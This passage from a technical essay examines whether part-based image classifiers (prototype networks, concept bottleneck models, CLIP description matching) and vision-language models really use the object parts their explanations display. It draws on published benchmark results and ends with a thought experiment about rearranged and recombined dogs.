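The picture of each prototype comes from an earlier stage of training. The prototypes start as adjustable numbers, which training moves towards cell vectors from photographs of their own species and away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species, and shows the user that piece of the photograph.

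### What the sum leaves out

Taking the maximum discards the position of the match. If the head matched below the wing bars instead of above them, with the same similarities, the score wouldn't change. The final stage of ProtoPNet therefore has no term for relations between parts. It also does little to reuse parts across species, because each prototype belongs to one species, even if many species have nearly the same beak. Unlike BagNet, it counts only the best match for each prototype, so five loose wheels would be no better evidence of a bicycle than one.

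The convolutional network may still use relations between parts when it calculates the cell vectors. The vector for a cell over the head, for example, could depend on whether there is a body below. The display would then credit the head alone with a score that also depends on the body.

Training doesn't require a prototype to correspond to a part, because the labels specify only the species. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to gather on the most distinctive region, even when the training includes penalties meant to spread them out. Ten boxes in an explanation may therefore all mark the same evidence.

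### Evidence from outside the box

The similarity score can depend on pixels outside the box, even though the box suggests that it comes from those inside. This is because the receptive field of a cell in a deep convolutional network usually extends far beyond the 32-pixel square that the display assigns to it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and searched for small changes to the pixels outside its box that would lower that similarity. No such change could have any effect if the score depended only on the pixels inside the box.

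They then compared the old box $b$ with the new box $b'$, and the old maximum similarity $g$ with the new one $g'$:

$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{\text{area}(b \cap b')}{\text{area}(b \cup b')} \qquad \text{activation change} = \frac{g - g'}{g}$$

The table shows the averages for CUB. The first three versions of ProtoPNet use ResNet-34 to calculate the grid.

| Version of ProtoPNet | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
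|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random masks in training | 16.7% | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Random masks and alignment penalty | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Standard training, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 71.0% | 64.9% |

Sliding a box sideways by about a seventh of its width would produce a location change of 24%. The prototype also lost almost a quarter of its similarity, although no pixel in the original box changed. VGG-16 was less affected, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its narrower receptive field.

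The random masks are grey or noise rectangles that cover pieces of the training photographs. The alignment penalty is computed by running the network on each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and it penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Both measures change what the network computes, as well as what it displays, because it has to learn features that depend less on distant pixels. Masking alone produced most of the reduction in activation change and also raised ordinary accuracy.

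The search looks for the most damaging changes, so these figures don't measure how often the surroundings matter in ordinary photographs. The search may also miss the worst case, especially in a network whose training has made it harder to disturb. A low score is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that the evidence comes from the box.

Attention causes the same problem in vision transformers. After a few layers, the vector at a bird's head may describe the tail too. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, prevented this mixing by processing each highlighted region alone, with all other squares deleted from the network's input. They also painted over regions of the photograph with a uniform average colour and recorded how each region's score changed.

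The table shows results on CUB for three designs. ProtoPNet here uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. ProtoViT builds each prototype from up to four small squares, and PDiscoFormer divides the bird into a fixed set of larger parts.

| Design | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining | Score left when the region is erased | Score change when all else is erased |
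|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% | 9.8% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 66.0% | 42.8% |

Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so ProtoViT lost practically all its ability to identify birds. Accuracy fell in each design partly because the networks had never processed a region alone. Retraining the last layers should correct much of that effect, but ProtoPNet remained almost 29 points below its original accuracy. ProtoViT's regions are also very small. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger ones, its accuracy on isolated regions rose to 44.8%, still far below 82.5%.

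The figures for erased regions call for more caution, because ProtoViT's scores hardly changed whether its own region or everything else was erased. This would happen if its similarities were fairly high for almost any input, adding a roughly constant amount to every species' score. That amount wouldn't affect the decision, which depends on how the scores compare, but it would inflate the share of the score that seems to come from outside the region. The collapse in accuracy is better evidence of the problem, because a constant addition to the scores can't explain it.

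PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, so larger parts evidently contain enough information to identify most of these birds. The original network relied on information from outside its parts even though it could have managed with much less information.

### Vectors that match and pictures that don't

Even if a score came entirely from the box, it might not reflect the resemblance that the user sees. ProtoPNet measures closeness between vectors, and two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patches that the network matches look alike to people, and whether the network matches patches that look alike to people.

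For the first experiment, they trained three ProtoPNets on CUB and chose photographs in which a head prototype correctly matched the bird's head. They then calculated noise that would lower the similarity to the prototype at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can't see. In their examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach, often with a similarity of 4 or more, which is very high for these networks. The networks still identified the species correctly, so checking the label would not have revealed the wrong match.

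Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result isn't very surprising, since tailored noise is a known weakness of neural networks. Their second experiment used a kind of damage that occurs in practice. They saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, at 20% quality, and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice, but here they were a clue to the species.

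The networks matched compressed test photographs to sensible-looking prototypes with high similarity. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced a test photograph with its uncompressed original, its similarity to the same prototype dropped sharply. Accuracy dropped as well, so the networks had been using the compression marks to classify. The display still highlighted parts of the bird, so a user would have concluded that the network recognised a head, when much of the similarity came from the compression marks.

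The experiment shows that the display would not reveal a ProtoPNet's dependence on a clue like this one. It doesn't show that ordinary ProtoPNets have such a dependence, because Hoffmann and colleagues planted the clue. Concept bottleneck models name each attribute they use, whereas ProtoPNet's users have to work out from two pictures what the similarity consists of. Training on noisy or varied images makes the matches more robust, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

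### Car parts in a bird classifier

ProtoPNet and its successors make decisions by comparing vectors. The prototype picture beside the box only shows where a vector came from and plays no role in the decision. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated this in *Birds look like cars* by giving bird classifiers prototypes from photographs of cars.

They first trained ProtoViT on CUB in the usual way. For each stored prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the group of small squares whose vectors were most similar to it, and replaced the prototype with those vectors. They then trained the classifier further. The model's explanations now compared birds with pieces of cars. In one case, a bird's eye matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

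| Network inside ProtoViT | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

When Baniecki and Biecek used photographs of cars in the ordinary training procedure, without this careful matching, the CaiT version reached only 74.5%.

The prototypes probably serve as reference points, much as landmarks of any kind let someone work out their location if they know their distance to enough of them. A couple of thousand similarity scores may preserve most of the information in a bird's features, even if the prototypes come from cars. The final weights then use these scores to predict the species.

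High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a prototype's picture is meaningful. The pictures in a normally trained model are not necessarily as misleading, because each vector comes from a bird of the right species, whereas the car pictures appeared only because Baniecki and Biecek put them there. A bird picture may still mislead if the user sees a beak but the vector mainly encodes a colour, though their experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

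### Whether a prototype keeps to one part

If a prototype stands for a beak, it should match beaks in other photographs. In 2023 Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed two scores to check this. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same labelled part across images, and stability measures whether it still matches that part after the image is altered. *OPAL* (2026) points out that both scores require part labels, which only CUB provides among five commonly used collections. Good results on CUB's bird photographs may therefore not carry over to cars or furniture.

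Tomczyk and colleagues calculated both scores for the transformer designs. ProtoPNet scored 2.5 out of 100 for consistency, which means its prototypes hardly ever corresponded to a single part of the bird, and 54.6 for stability. ProtoViT scored 30.0 and 71.5. A newer classifier by Zhijie Zhu and colleagues, which derives its prototypes from the features of a large pretrained network, scored 63.0 and 79.3.

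These scores measure where the box lands, so they can be high even when much of the evidence comes from outside it. In the classifier by Zhijie Zhu's group, the boxes landed fairly reliably on the same part. But its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.6% when Tomczyk and colleagues processed its regions alone, which shows that the classifier's scores relied heavily on the rest of the bird.

Consistency may also come from how a model was trained. *OPAL* notes that LucidPPN, the most consistent model in its comparison, was trained with part outlines from another program, which may explain some of its advantage. The score would still be correct, but the parts wouldn't have emerged from learning to identify birds.

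### What people can do with the explanations

People can find an explanation convincing even when it doesn't help them. For this reason, Sunnie Kim and colleagues designed HIVE, a protocol published in 2022, to give people tasks to do with an explanation instead of only asking whether they like it. They used it to compare prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method. Baniecki and Biecek cite the study for its evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to see a likeness because one expects it. If a display puts a box and a picture side by side, people may see a resemblance because the layout implies one.

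Tomczyk and colleagues followed this protocol in a small pilot study with 33 people. Participants saw explanations for bird photographs and had to choose the true species from four candidates, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. They also had to predict which species the model would choose.

| Explanation | Chose the true species | Predicted the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
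| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

Tomczyk and colleagues designed IsoPartFormer themselves. The percentages correspond to 99 answers per method, so IsoPartFormer beat ProtoViT by only four correct species and five correct predictions. They report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The safest conclusion is that none of these displays made the models easy to predict, since people foresaw the model's choice about half the time at best, even with only four possibilities.

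### Redesigning the network

Nauta and colleagues introduced PIP-Net in 2023 to bring similarity between vectors closer to visual similarity. During training, the network processes two altered versions of the same image and learns to give them matching prototypes. The prototype scores at each position add up to a fixed total, so one prototype usually dominates. Any prototype can count towards any category, and the weights can't be negative, so the result can be read as a score sheet on which prototypes only add points.

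This changes the computation as well as the display. Sharing prototypes between categories allows the reuse that ProtoPNet lacks, and the paired images push the network towards features that persist when an image is altered in ordinary ways. But PIP-Net also takes the maximum over positions, so its final sum doesn't include relations between parts. Its design doesn't restrict receptive fields either, so a prototype's score can still depend on pixels outside the displayed patch.

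ProtoViT mainly improves how the parts are displayed. Up to four small squares can follow the outline of a wing or a beak better than one rectangle can. The network does calculate its similarity from those squares, but attention has already mixed information from the whole image into their features. This is why ProtoViT can show neat, part-like regions and still fail almost completely when given only those regions.

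IsoPartFormer prevents the mixing. It first divides the bird into six parts, without using part labels, and processes each part separately. It then processes each of the 15 possible pairs. The score for a species is the sum

$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{u<v} z_c^{(uv)}$$

where $z_c^{(k)}$ depends only on the pixels of part $k$, and $z_c^{(uv)}$ only on the pixels of parts $u$ and $v$. The largest version identified 91.9% of the birds in CUB, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention.

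Tomczyk and colleagues also compared the contribution that each explanation assigned to a part with the effect of erasing that part from the photograph. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.11 for ProtoViT. IsoPartFormer's explanations also passed the randomisation check used for heat maps. On this evidence, its explanations are much more faithful than those of the earlier designs, although synthetic birds with removable parts, such as those in FunnyBirds, would allow a cleaner test than erasing parts with patches of uniform colour.

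The formula has a term for each part and a term for each pair, like the one for part-based computation, but its pair terms are not quite the relations that the definition requires. IsoPartFormer re-centres every part before processing it, so a pair term can depend on which head appears with which wing, but not directly on which of them is higher up. Adding the pair terms raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs that were hardest to identify from single parts.

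### A description made only of concepts

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to closing the gap between what a model displays and what it computes. It converts the image into a short description, and the rest of the system uses only that description. It starts from the features of DINOv2, which it leaves unchanged, and assigns each position in the image to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, with at most 16 per image. Each concept present also gets a code, called an attribute, for how it looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer, the decoder, then reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the concepts, their positions and their attributes.

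DisParQ learns without category labels. To measure how much the description preserves, Pardyl and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the reconstructed summary. It reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's own summary. They also tested whether a concept means the same thing in different kinds of object. Given a labelled part in one image, they searched all the other images for the region with the most similar concepts, and that region was the same kind of part 79.7% of the time. A control based only on which part names tend to occur together was right 43.9% of the time.

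DisParQ represents regions separately, reuses its concepts across categories, and gives the decoder the positions it would need to use spatial relations. These features improve both the computation and the display, but they don't show whether the decoder uses the relations. Changing the concepts' positions in the description while keeping their attributes would test this directly.

The attributes complicate the explanation because a user sees "wheel", while the decoder receives "wheel" and a code that could contain much more information. Each code consists of 16 numbers with 64 possible values apiece, which allows 64<sup>16</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, different codes for a single concept. Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, and the attributes of a given concept tend to group by the category of the image. This might be because different vehicles have different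 wheels. But DINOv2's attention has already mixed information from the whole image into each position, so the wheel's code might also describe the rest of the car. Processing each region alone, as Tomczyk and colleagues did, would help show whether the code describes only the wheel.

Pardyl and colleagues measure a concept's importance by how far the score for the predicted category falls when they delete that concept from the description. The four most important concepts accounted for between 56% and 100% of all such falls. This shows that the decoder depends on those entries. But if the entry for the wheel also contains information about the rest of the car, deleting it removes that information too, and the test counts the whole effect as the wheel's importance.

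Pardyl and colleagues also ran a study with 120 people, using concepts from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, which links its concepts to words. Participants saw image patches that illustrated a concept and had to find the matching region in a new image. They could choose one of four marked regions or "none of the above", and the right answer was the region where the model located the concept.

| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net |
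|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 69.3% | 53.2% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% |

People found the right region for CFM's concepts only about half the time, and they rated DisParQ's concepts the most consistent overall. DisParQ's advantage over PIP-Net in how often people found the right region was negligible for birds, the usual test for these designs, and largest for the more varied objects in PartImageNet.

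The task measures whether people can predict where a model will place a concept, so a model could pass it with concepts that have no influence on its answer. Another experiment suggests that making concepts more useful for classification can make them less recognisable. It used ProtoQuant, a related design that also learns a dictionary of prototypes. When Pardyl and colleagues first trained its underlying network on category labels, accuracy on PartImageNet rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of searches that found the same kind of part fell from 79.2% to 30.7%. The features that best separated the categories were evidently not the best for distinguishing a head from a leg.

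## Models that name parts in words

Prototype networks show patches of images and leave users to work out which property of each patch matters. Other models name parts in words, such as "black wing" or "has a beak". The words are clearer, but a model that outputs "black wing" might have detected black on the wing, or it might have recognised a crow from its head and inferred the wing's colour. Even if it did detect the black wing, it may not have used that to identify the crow. An ordinary photograph of a crow can lead to the same words in all these cases, so experimenters have to alter the photograph or the model to tell them apart.

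### Attributes between the image and the label

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of attributes from an image and then predicts the category from those attributes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models on the CUB bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A convolutional network gives each attribute $j$ a score $a_j$, and a single further layer calculates a score for each species $c$:

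$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j + b_c$$

The weight $w_{cj}$ measures how strongly the attribute counts for or against the species, and $b_c$ is a constant. Many species share each attribute, which is a form of reuse, but the sum has no terms for relations between parts. A user who notices a wrong attribute can correct it and see how the species scores change.

When the attribute stage learned only from attribute labels, and the species stage then learned from its predictions, the model identified 75.7% of the birds. When both stages learned together, so that mistakes about species also changed how the network scored attributes, accuracy rose to 80.1%. An ordinary network reached 82.5%. Both bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the attributes correctly.

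That 97% is weaker evidence than it seems because of how the labels were made. Annotators had described each photograph separately, but their labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled that way, even one whose wings were out of view. A model can therefore get every attribute right by identifying the species and predicting the attributes assigned to it.

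Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the majority-vote labels agree with the original ones in only about 82% of cases. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore probably fall well short of 97%. Annotators' mistakes explain some of the disagreement, but even for the labels annotators were surest of, agreement is only about 84%.

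They also trained simple classifiers to identify the species using only the annotators' labels for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The models may pick up legitimate details that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as the exact shade of a wing. But the attribute scores could also contain information about the species from elsewhere in the image.

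### Covering the wing

If a model predicts wing colour from the wing, covering the wing should change the prediction and covering the head should not. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) call this property locality and test it in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* In bird photographs, they blacked out the area around one part but left any pixels closer to another part. They also used photographs of everyday scenes, in which the attributes were objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows the average change in attribute scores, which range from 0 to 1. Label-free models learn their attributes using other AI models instead of human annotators. Concept embedding models represent each attribute with a list of numbers.

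| Model | Images | Attribute's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free | Birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding | Birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Standard concept bottleneck | Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | Everyday scenes | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On birds, it made almost no difference which region was covered. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues suggest that the models predict it from the body or head. The standard model did somewhat better on everyday scenes, perhaps because a bowl often appears without a spoon, whereas a species' tail nearly always appears with the same head. Raman and colleagues also prove that a model can predict one attribute accurately from the others alone if the attributes are strongly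 enough correlated.

They tried a harsher test on artificial pictures of squares and triangles, in which one shape gave no information about the next. For each shape, they searched for the change elsewhere in the picture that would most alter the model's score for it. These changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Like the similar search on ProtoPNet, this test shows that distant pixels can affect a score, but it doesn't measure how much they do in ordinary images.

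Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts of birds instead of blacking them out. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered an attribute's score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random region, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The predicted species therefore often depended on the blurred part, even though the attribute score shown to the user barely did.

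One reason is that a concept embedding model can pass information to its species stage that its displayed scores don't contain. A classifier given only those scores identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself.

### Tying attributes to their parts

The most direct way to keep attribute scores local is to limit how much of the image each score can use. Saralajew and colleagues used a BagNet, which computed each attribute score from a single square 33 pixels wide. A classifier using these scores identified 43% of the birds, compared with 72% using scores from a ResNet-50. The lower figure is close to the 37.5% achievable from the human labels, which suggests that much of the ResNet-50's extra accuracy came from evidence spread over a larger area.

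But the squares were often on the wrong part. When the model learned from majority-vote labels, it predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. These labels were the same for all birds of a species, so the head, which is a good clue to the species, was also a good clue to every other attribute. The chosen square was near the right part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. Training on the original labels for each photograph changed these figures to 59% and 46%, although the model still rarely found the tail (8%) or legs (4%).

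Other researchers guide the model towards the right region during training. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes checking the result with a score based on whether an attribute's heat map falls on the annotated part. A heat map can be in the right place without showing what the attribute score depends on, so *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also deletes the part and measures how much of the attribute score remains.

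Jeon and colleagues used CLIP to estimate which attributes each patch of an image shows, and trained their model to base each attribute's score on the matching patches. On photographs of cars, its heat maps included the right part for 71.6% of attributes, compared with 20.9% for an earlier model, VLG-CBM. When they blacked out the part, the attribute scores still kept 82.1% of their value, compared with 91.3% for VLG-CBM. The heat maps improved far more than the scores' dependence on the right part.

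In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) gives the model 12 separate summaries of the image, one for each part of a bird. Attributes of a part can use only that part's summary, while attributes such as overall size use a summary of the whole bird. This doesn't guarantee that the "wing" summary describes the wing, so Ramachandram also trains the model to focus on the right place, using photographs with marked parts. The table shows how the number of marked photographs affected the results.

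| Photographs with marked parts | Attention peak on the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Just 27 marked photographs greatly changed which image regions the model used for each part, but species accuracy rose by only about 2 points. A model can evidently identify birds well while basing its "beak" attributes on other parts of the image, so good accuracy is not evidence that it uses the parts it names.

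Ramachandram calls the link between attributes and parts a structural guarantee, because a wing attribute cannot use the "beak" summary. But the summaries are built from the features of DINOv3, a vision transformer that may already have mixed information about the beak into the features at the wing. Processing the wing alone, as Tomczyk and colleagues did with the regions of prototype networks, would test this link better.

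Training a model on species and attributes together also lets extra information into the attribute scores. Ramachandram's jointly trained model reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for one whose attribute stage was trained without species labels. Corrupting half the attributes at random nearly destroyed the second model's accuracy but barely changed the first model's. Ramachandram infers that the exact values of the jointly trained scores contain information about the species beyond whether each attribute is present.

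### Matching an image to phrases

Concept bottleneck models need training, but CLIP can compare an image with any phrase. Menon and Vondrick (2023) used this ability in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for features that would help to distinguish each category in a photograph. CLIP then scored the image against each resulting description, and the category with the highest average score won. If $D(c)$ is the set of descriptions for category $c$, and $\phi(d, x)$ is how well description $d$ matches image $x$, then

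$$s(c, x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d, x)$$

In one example, a picture scores 25.54 for "cannoli". This is the average of 27.6 for "chocolate chips", 25.4 for "an Italian pastry", 25.0 each for "a tube-shaped shell" and "filled with sweetened ricotta", and 24.7 for "made of fried dough". The picture scores 28.17 for "ceviche", so the method ranks that answer higher. A user can see which phrases contributed most, although some, such as "an Italian pastry", do not describe anything visible.

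The GPT-3 descriptions improved accuracy over category names alone, which might suggest that CLIP was finding the features described. Roth and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance* by keeping the category names but replacing the descriptions with random words and character strings. Average accuracy matched that of the GPT-3 descriptions.

The gain in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that CLIP uses the meaning of the descriptions. CLIP's score for a category name may vary with the wording around it, and averaging over several texts could reduce that variation whether or not the extra words make sense. In that case, the name "hen" would still provide most of the evidence, and adding "has a beak" would do little more than change the wording.

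Equal accuracy doesn't prove that CLIP makes no use of the descriptions, because real descriptions and random words might help with different images but produce the same overall accuracy. To test whether the score for "has a beak" depends on the beak, one could cover the beak and see whether that score falls more than the scores for other phrases. Roth and colleagues also found that adding a broad term does help when it clarifies an ambiguous category name, for example by specifying whether "crane" means the bird or the machine.

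*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports a similar result on eight image datasets. When there were many attributes, those written by language models performed almost the same as random words. A large set of arbitrary scores can apparently preserve enough information about an image to classify it, much as prototypes taken from cars could support a bird classifier. The study suggests that a much smaller set of well-chosen attributes might maintain accuracy.

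CLIP may also be poor at linking words to parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* reports that CLIP was much worse than LLaVA-1.5 at finding the right word for a marked region, such as a cat's tail. LLaVA-1.5 is a vision-language model built on CLIP's image encoder, so the weakness probably lies mainly in how CLIP's text encoder matches words to image features.

### Reporting parts that are missing

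Newer vision-language models answer questions about an object's parts in sentences. A model that mentions an aeroplane's engines may have detected them in the image, or it may only have learned that aeroplanes have engines. To distinguish these possibilities, Guo, Qian and colleagues removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs in *MissingBench-Verified* (July 2026). They made most of the edits with an image-editing model and the rest by hand, and people checked every edit.

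Ten models had to classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, either of the first two answers counted as correct. For the last column, the models also received a simulated object detector result, which always listed the part as not found.

| Model | Original: correct | Edited: "not visible" (correct) | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: correct with detector result |
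|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% | 65.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 0.8% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 24.6% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
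| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% | 57.6% |

Every model reported a missing part as visible in about a quarter or more of the edited photographs. With 118 images, the standard error is about 4 to 5 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The models also made different kinds of mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest correct answers but was also the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible, which Qwen 3.5 Flash did in more than half of the photographs.

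The detector result helped most models, but none got more than 73% right. When the models instead received it after giving a first answer, scores ranged from 48.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on what they have learned than on outside evidence. But some caution about relying on a detector is reasonable. OWLv2, a real detector that they also tested, found the part in only 47.4% of the original photographs at its default setting. Its failure to find a part would therefore be weak evidence that the part was missing.

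Guo and colleagues also let three models crop the image and adjust its brightness and contrast. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3.5 Flash gained only 4 to 5 points, and Qwen 3.5 Plus didn't improve. In one case, a model cropped the image around an aircraft's tail. The crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that it had cropped the stabiliser out by mistake.

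More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.2 was right 65.3% of the time with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that these models have learned to associate familiar objects with their usual parts, and that photographs of aeroplanes without engines are too rare in training to weaken the association. Some of the errors might instead come from a general tendency to answer "visible", which would also raise scores on the original photographs. Asking about parts that the object never has, such as wings on a dog, would help to measure that tendency.

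When a model recognises an aeroplane but reports engines that are absent, it must have inferred them from the rest of the picture, so they can't have helped it to recognise that aeroplane. The model might still use engines when they are present. The results apply only to these ten models, the newest of which date from early 2026, and later models may do better.

Counting questions about objects with an extra part could test the same expectation. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, the extra leg can't be explained by something hidden or outside the frame. An answer of "four" would suggest that the model relied on its knowledge of dogs. But the model might also be bad at counting, so experimenters should ask it to count five similar things that have no usual number, such as fence posts. An answer of "four" for an ordinary dog would show very little, because knowledge and counting give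 the same result.

### Where information about a part comes from

A model's answers don't show whether its image encoder supplied the information about a part or its language model filled it in. To address this, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* looks inside several older vision-language models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the related BakLLaVA. In each, CLIP's image encoder turns squares of the image into features, which a language model then processes through its own layers.

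The researchers took the language model's internal activity for the squares covering a part, such as a cat's tail, and converted it into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary. If the right word has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ words, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log V}$$

First place scores 1, and eighth place in a vocabulary of 32,000 scores about 0.8. These three models averaged roughly 0.8 or higher. The test is somewhat generous because it uses only the best-scoring square in each region.

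The researchers then blocked the exchange of information between the squares covering the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it in the language model alone lowered the scores only slightly, so the image encoder had already supplied most of the context needed. Blocking it in both the image encoder and the language model lowered them sharply. When the researchers restored the exchange in the language model but kept it blocked in the image encoder, the scores recovered most of the way, especially in the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The language model could therefore replace much of the missing context, although this was normally little needed.

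In the largest model, blocking the exchange in the last 6 of the image encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference, while blocking it in the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking it in all 24. These results suggest that layers 7 to 18 do the essential work, because keeping the exchange in only the first six layers brought almost no benefit. The study, however, concludes that the first six layers do essential work that the language model can't replace.

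This experiment shows that the visual features contain information about parts, but the encoder may infer some of that information from the whole animal. A square of plain fur could belong to a cat's tail or its leg, and the encoder may use the surrounding squares to tell which. In the same regions, the animal's name also ranked about as high as the part's name, so the experiment can't establish whether the model used the tail to recognise the cat or the other way round.

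## Changing one part at a time and combining the tests

An experiment that changes one thing usually leaves at least two explanations possible. For example, scrambling a dog's pieces and recombining parts of different dogs can each rule out only one of the three computations. Running both tests on the same model rules out more than either test alone, provided the images differ only in the intended way.

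### Three sets of dogs

Suppose an experimenter photographs 20 dogs from the side, on a white background, and scales the images so that the dogs are the same size. A program cuts each image at the dog's joints into a head, a trunk, a set of legs and a tail, then reassembles the pieces with a narrow gap at every cut. In the intact set, each dog's pieces are in their usual places. In the rearranged set, each dog's pieces are in the wrong places. In the recombined set, the pieces are in their usual places but come from four different dogs. All three sets have the same gaps, so the gaps alone can't explain a difference in results between them.

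Suppose also that the next-best category always scores 6, so a model answers "dog" only if "dog" scores more than 6. A bag of local features gives 4 points for the head and 2 each for the trunk, legs and tail, wherever they are. A whole-configuration matcher scores the image from 0 to 10 by how well it fits the closest stored dog. A part-based model gives up to 5 points for the parts (2 for the head and 1 for each of the others) and up to 5 for the relations (2 for head and trunk, 2 for trunk and legs, 1 for trunk and tail).

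| Computation | Intact | Rearranged | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of local features | 10 (right) | 10 (right) | 10 (right) |
| Whole-configuration matching | 9 (right) | 2 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| Part-based computation | 10 (right) | 5 (wrong) | 10 (right) |

Tests with intact dogs do not distinguish between the three models. Tests with rearranged dogs distinguish the bag model from the other two, and tests with recombined dogs do the same for the matcher. Identifying the part-based model therefore requires the results for both rearranged and recombined dogs.

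A real network would give less tidy results. With 100 images in each set, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so a fall from 95% to 60% would be convincing but a fall from 95% to 88% would not. The dogs should also have similar coats, because otherwise a model might reject a recombined dog for having curly fur next to smooth fur.

### A blurred template

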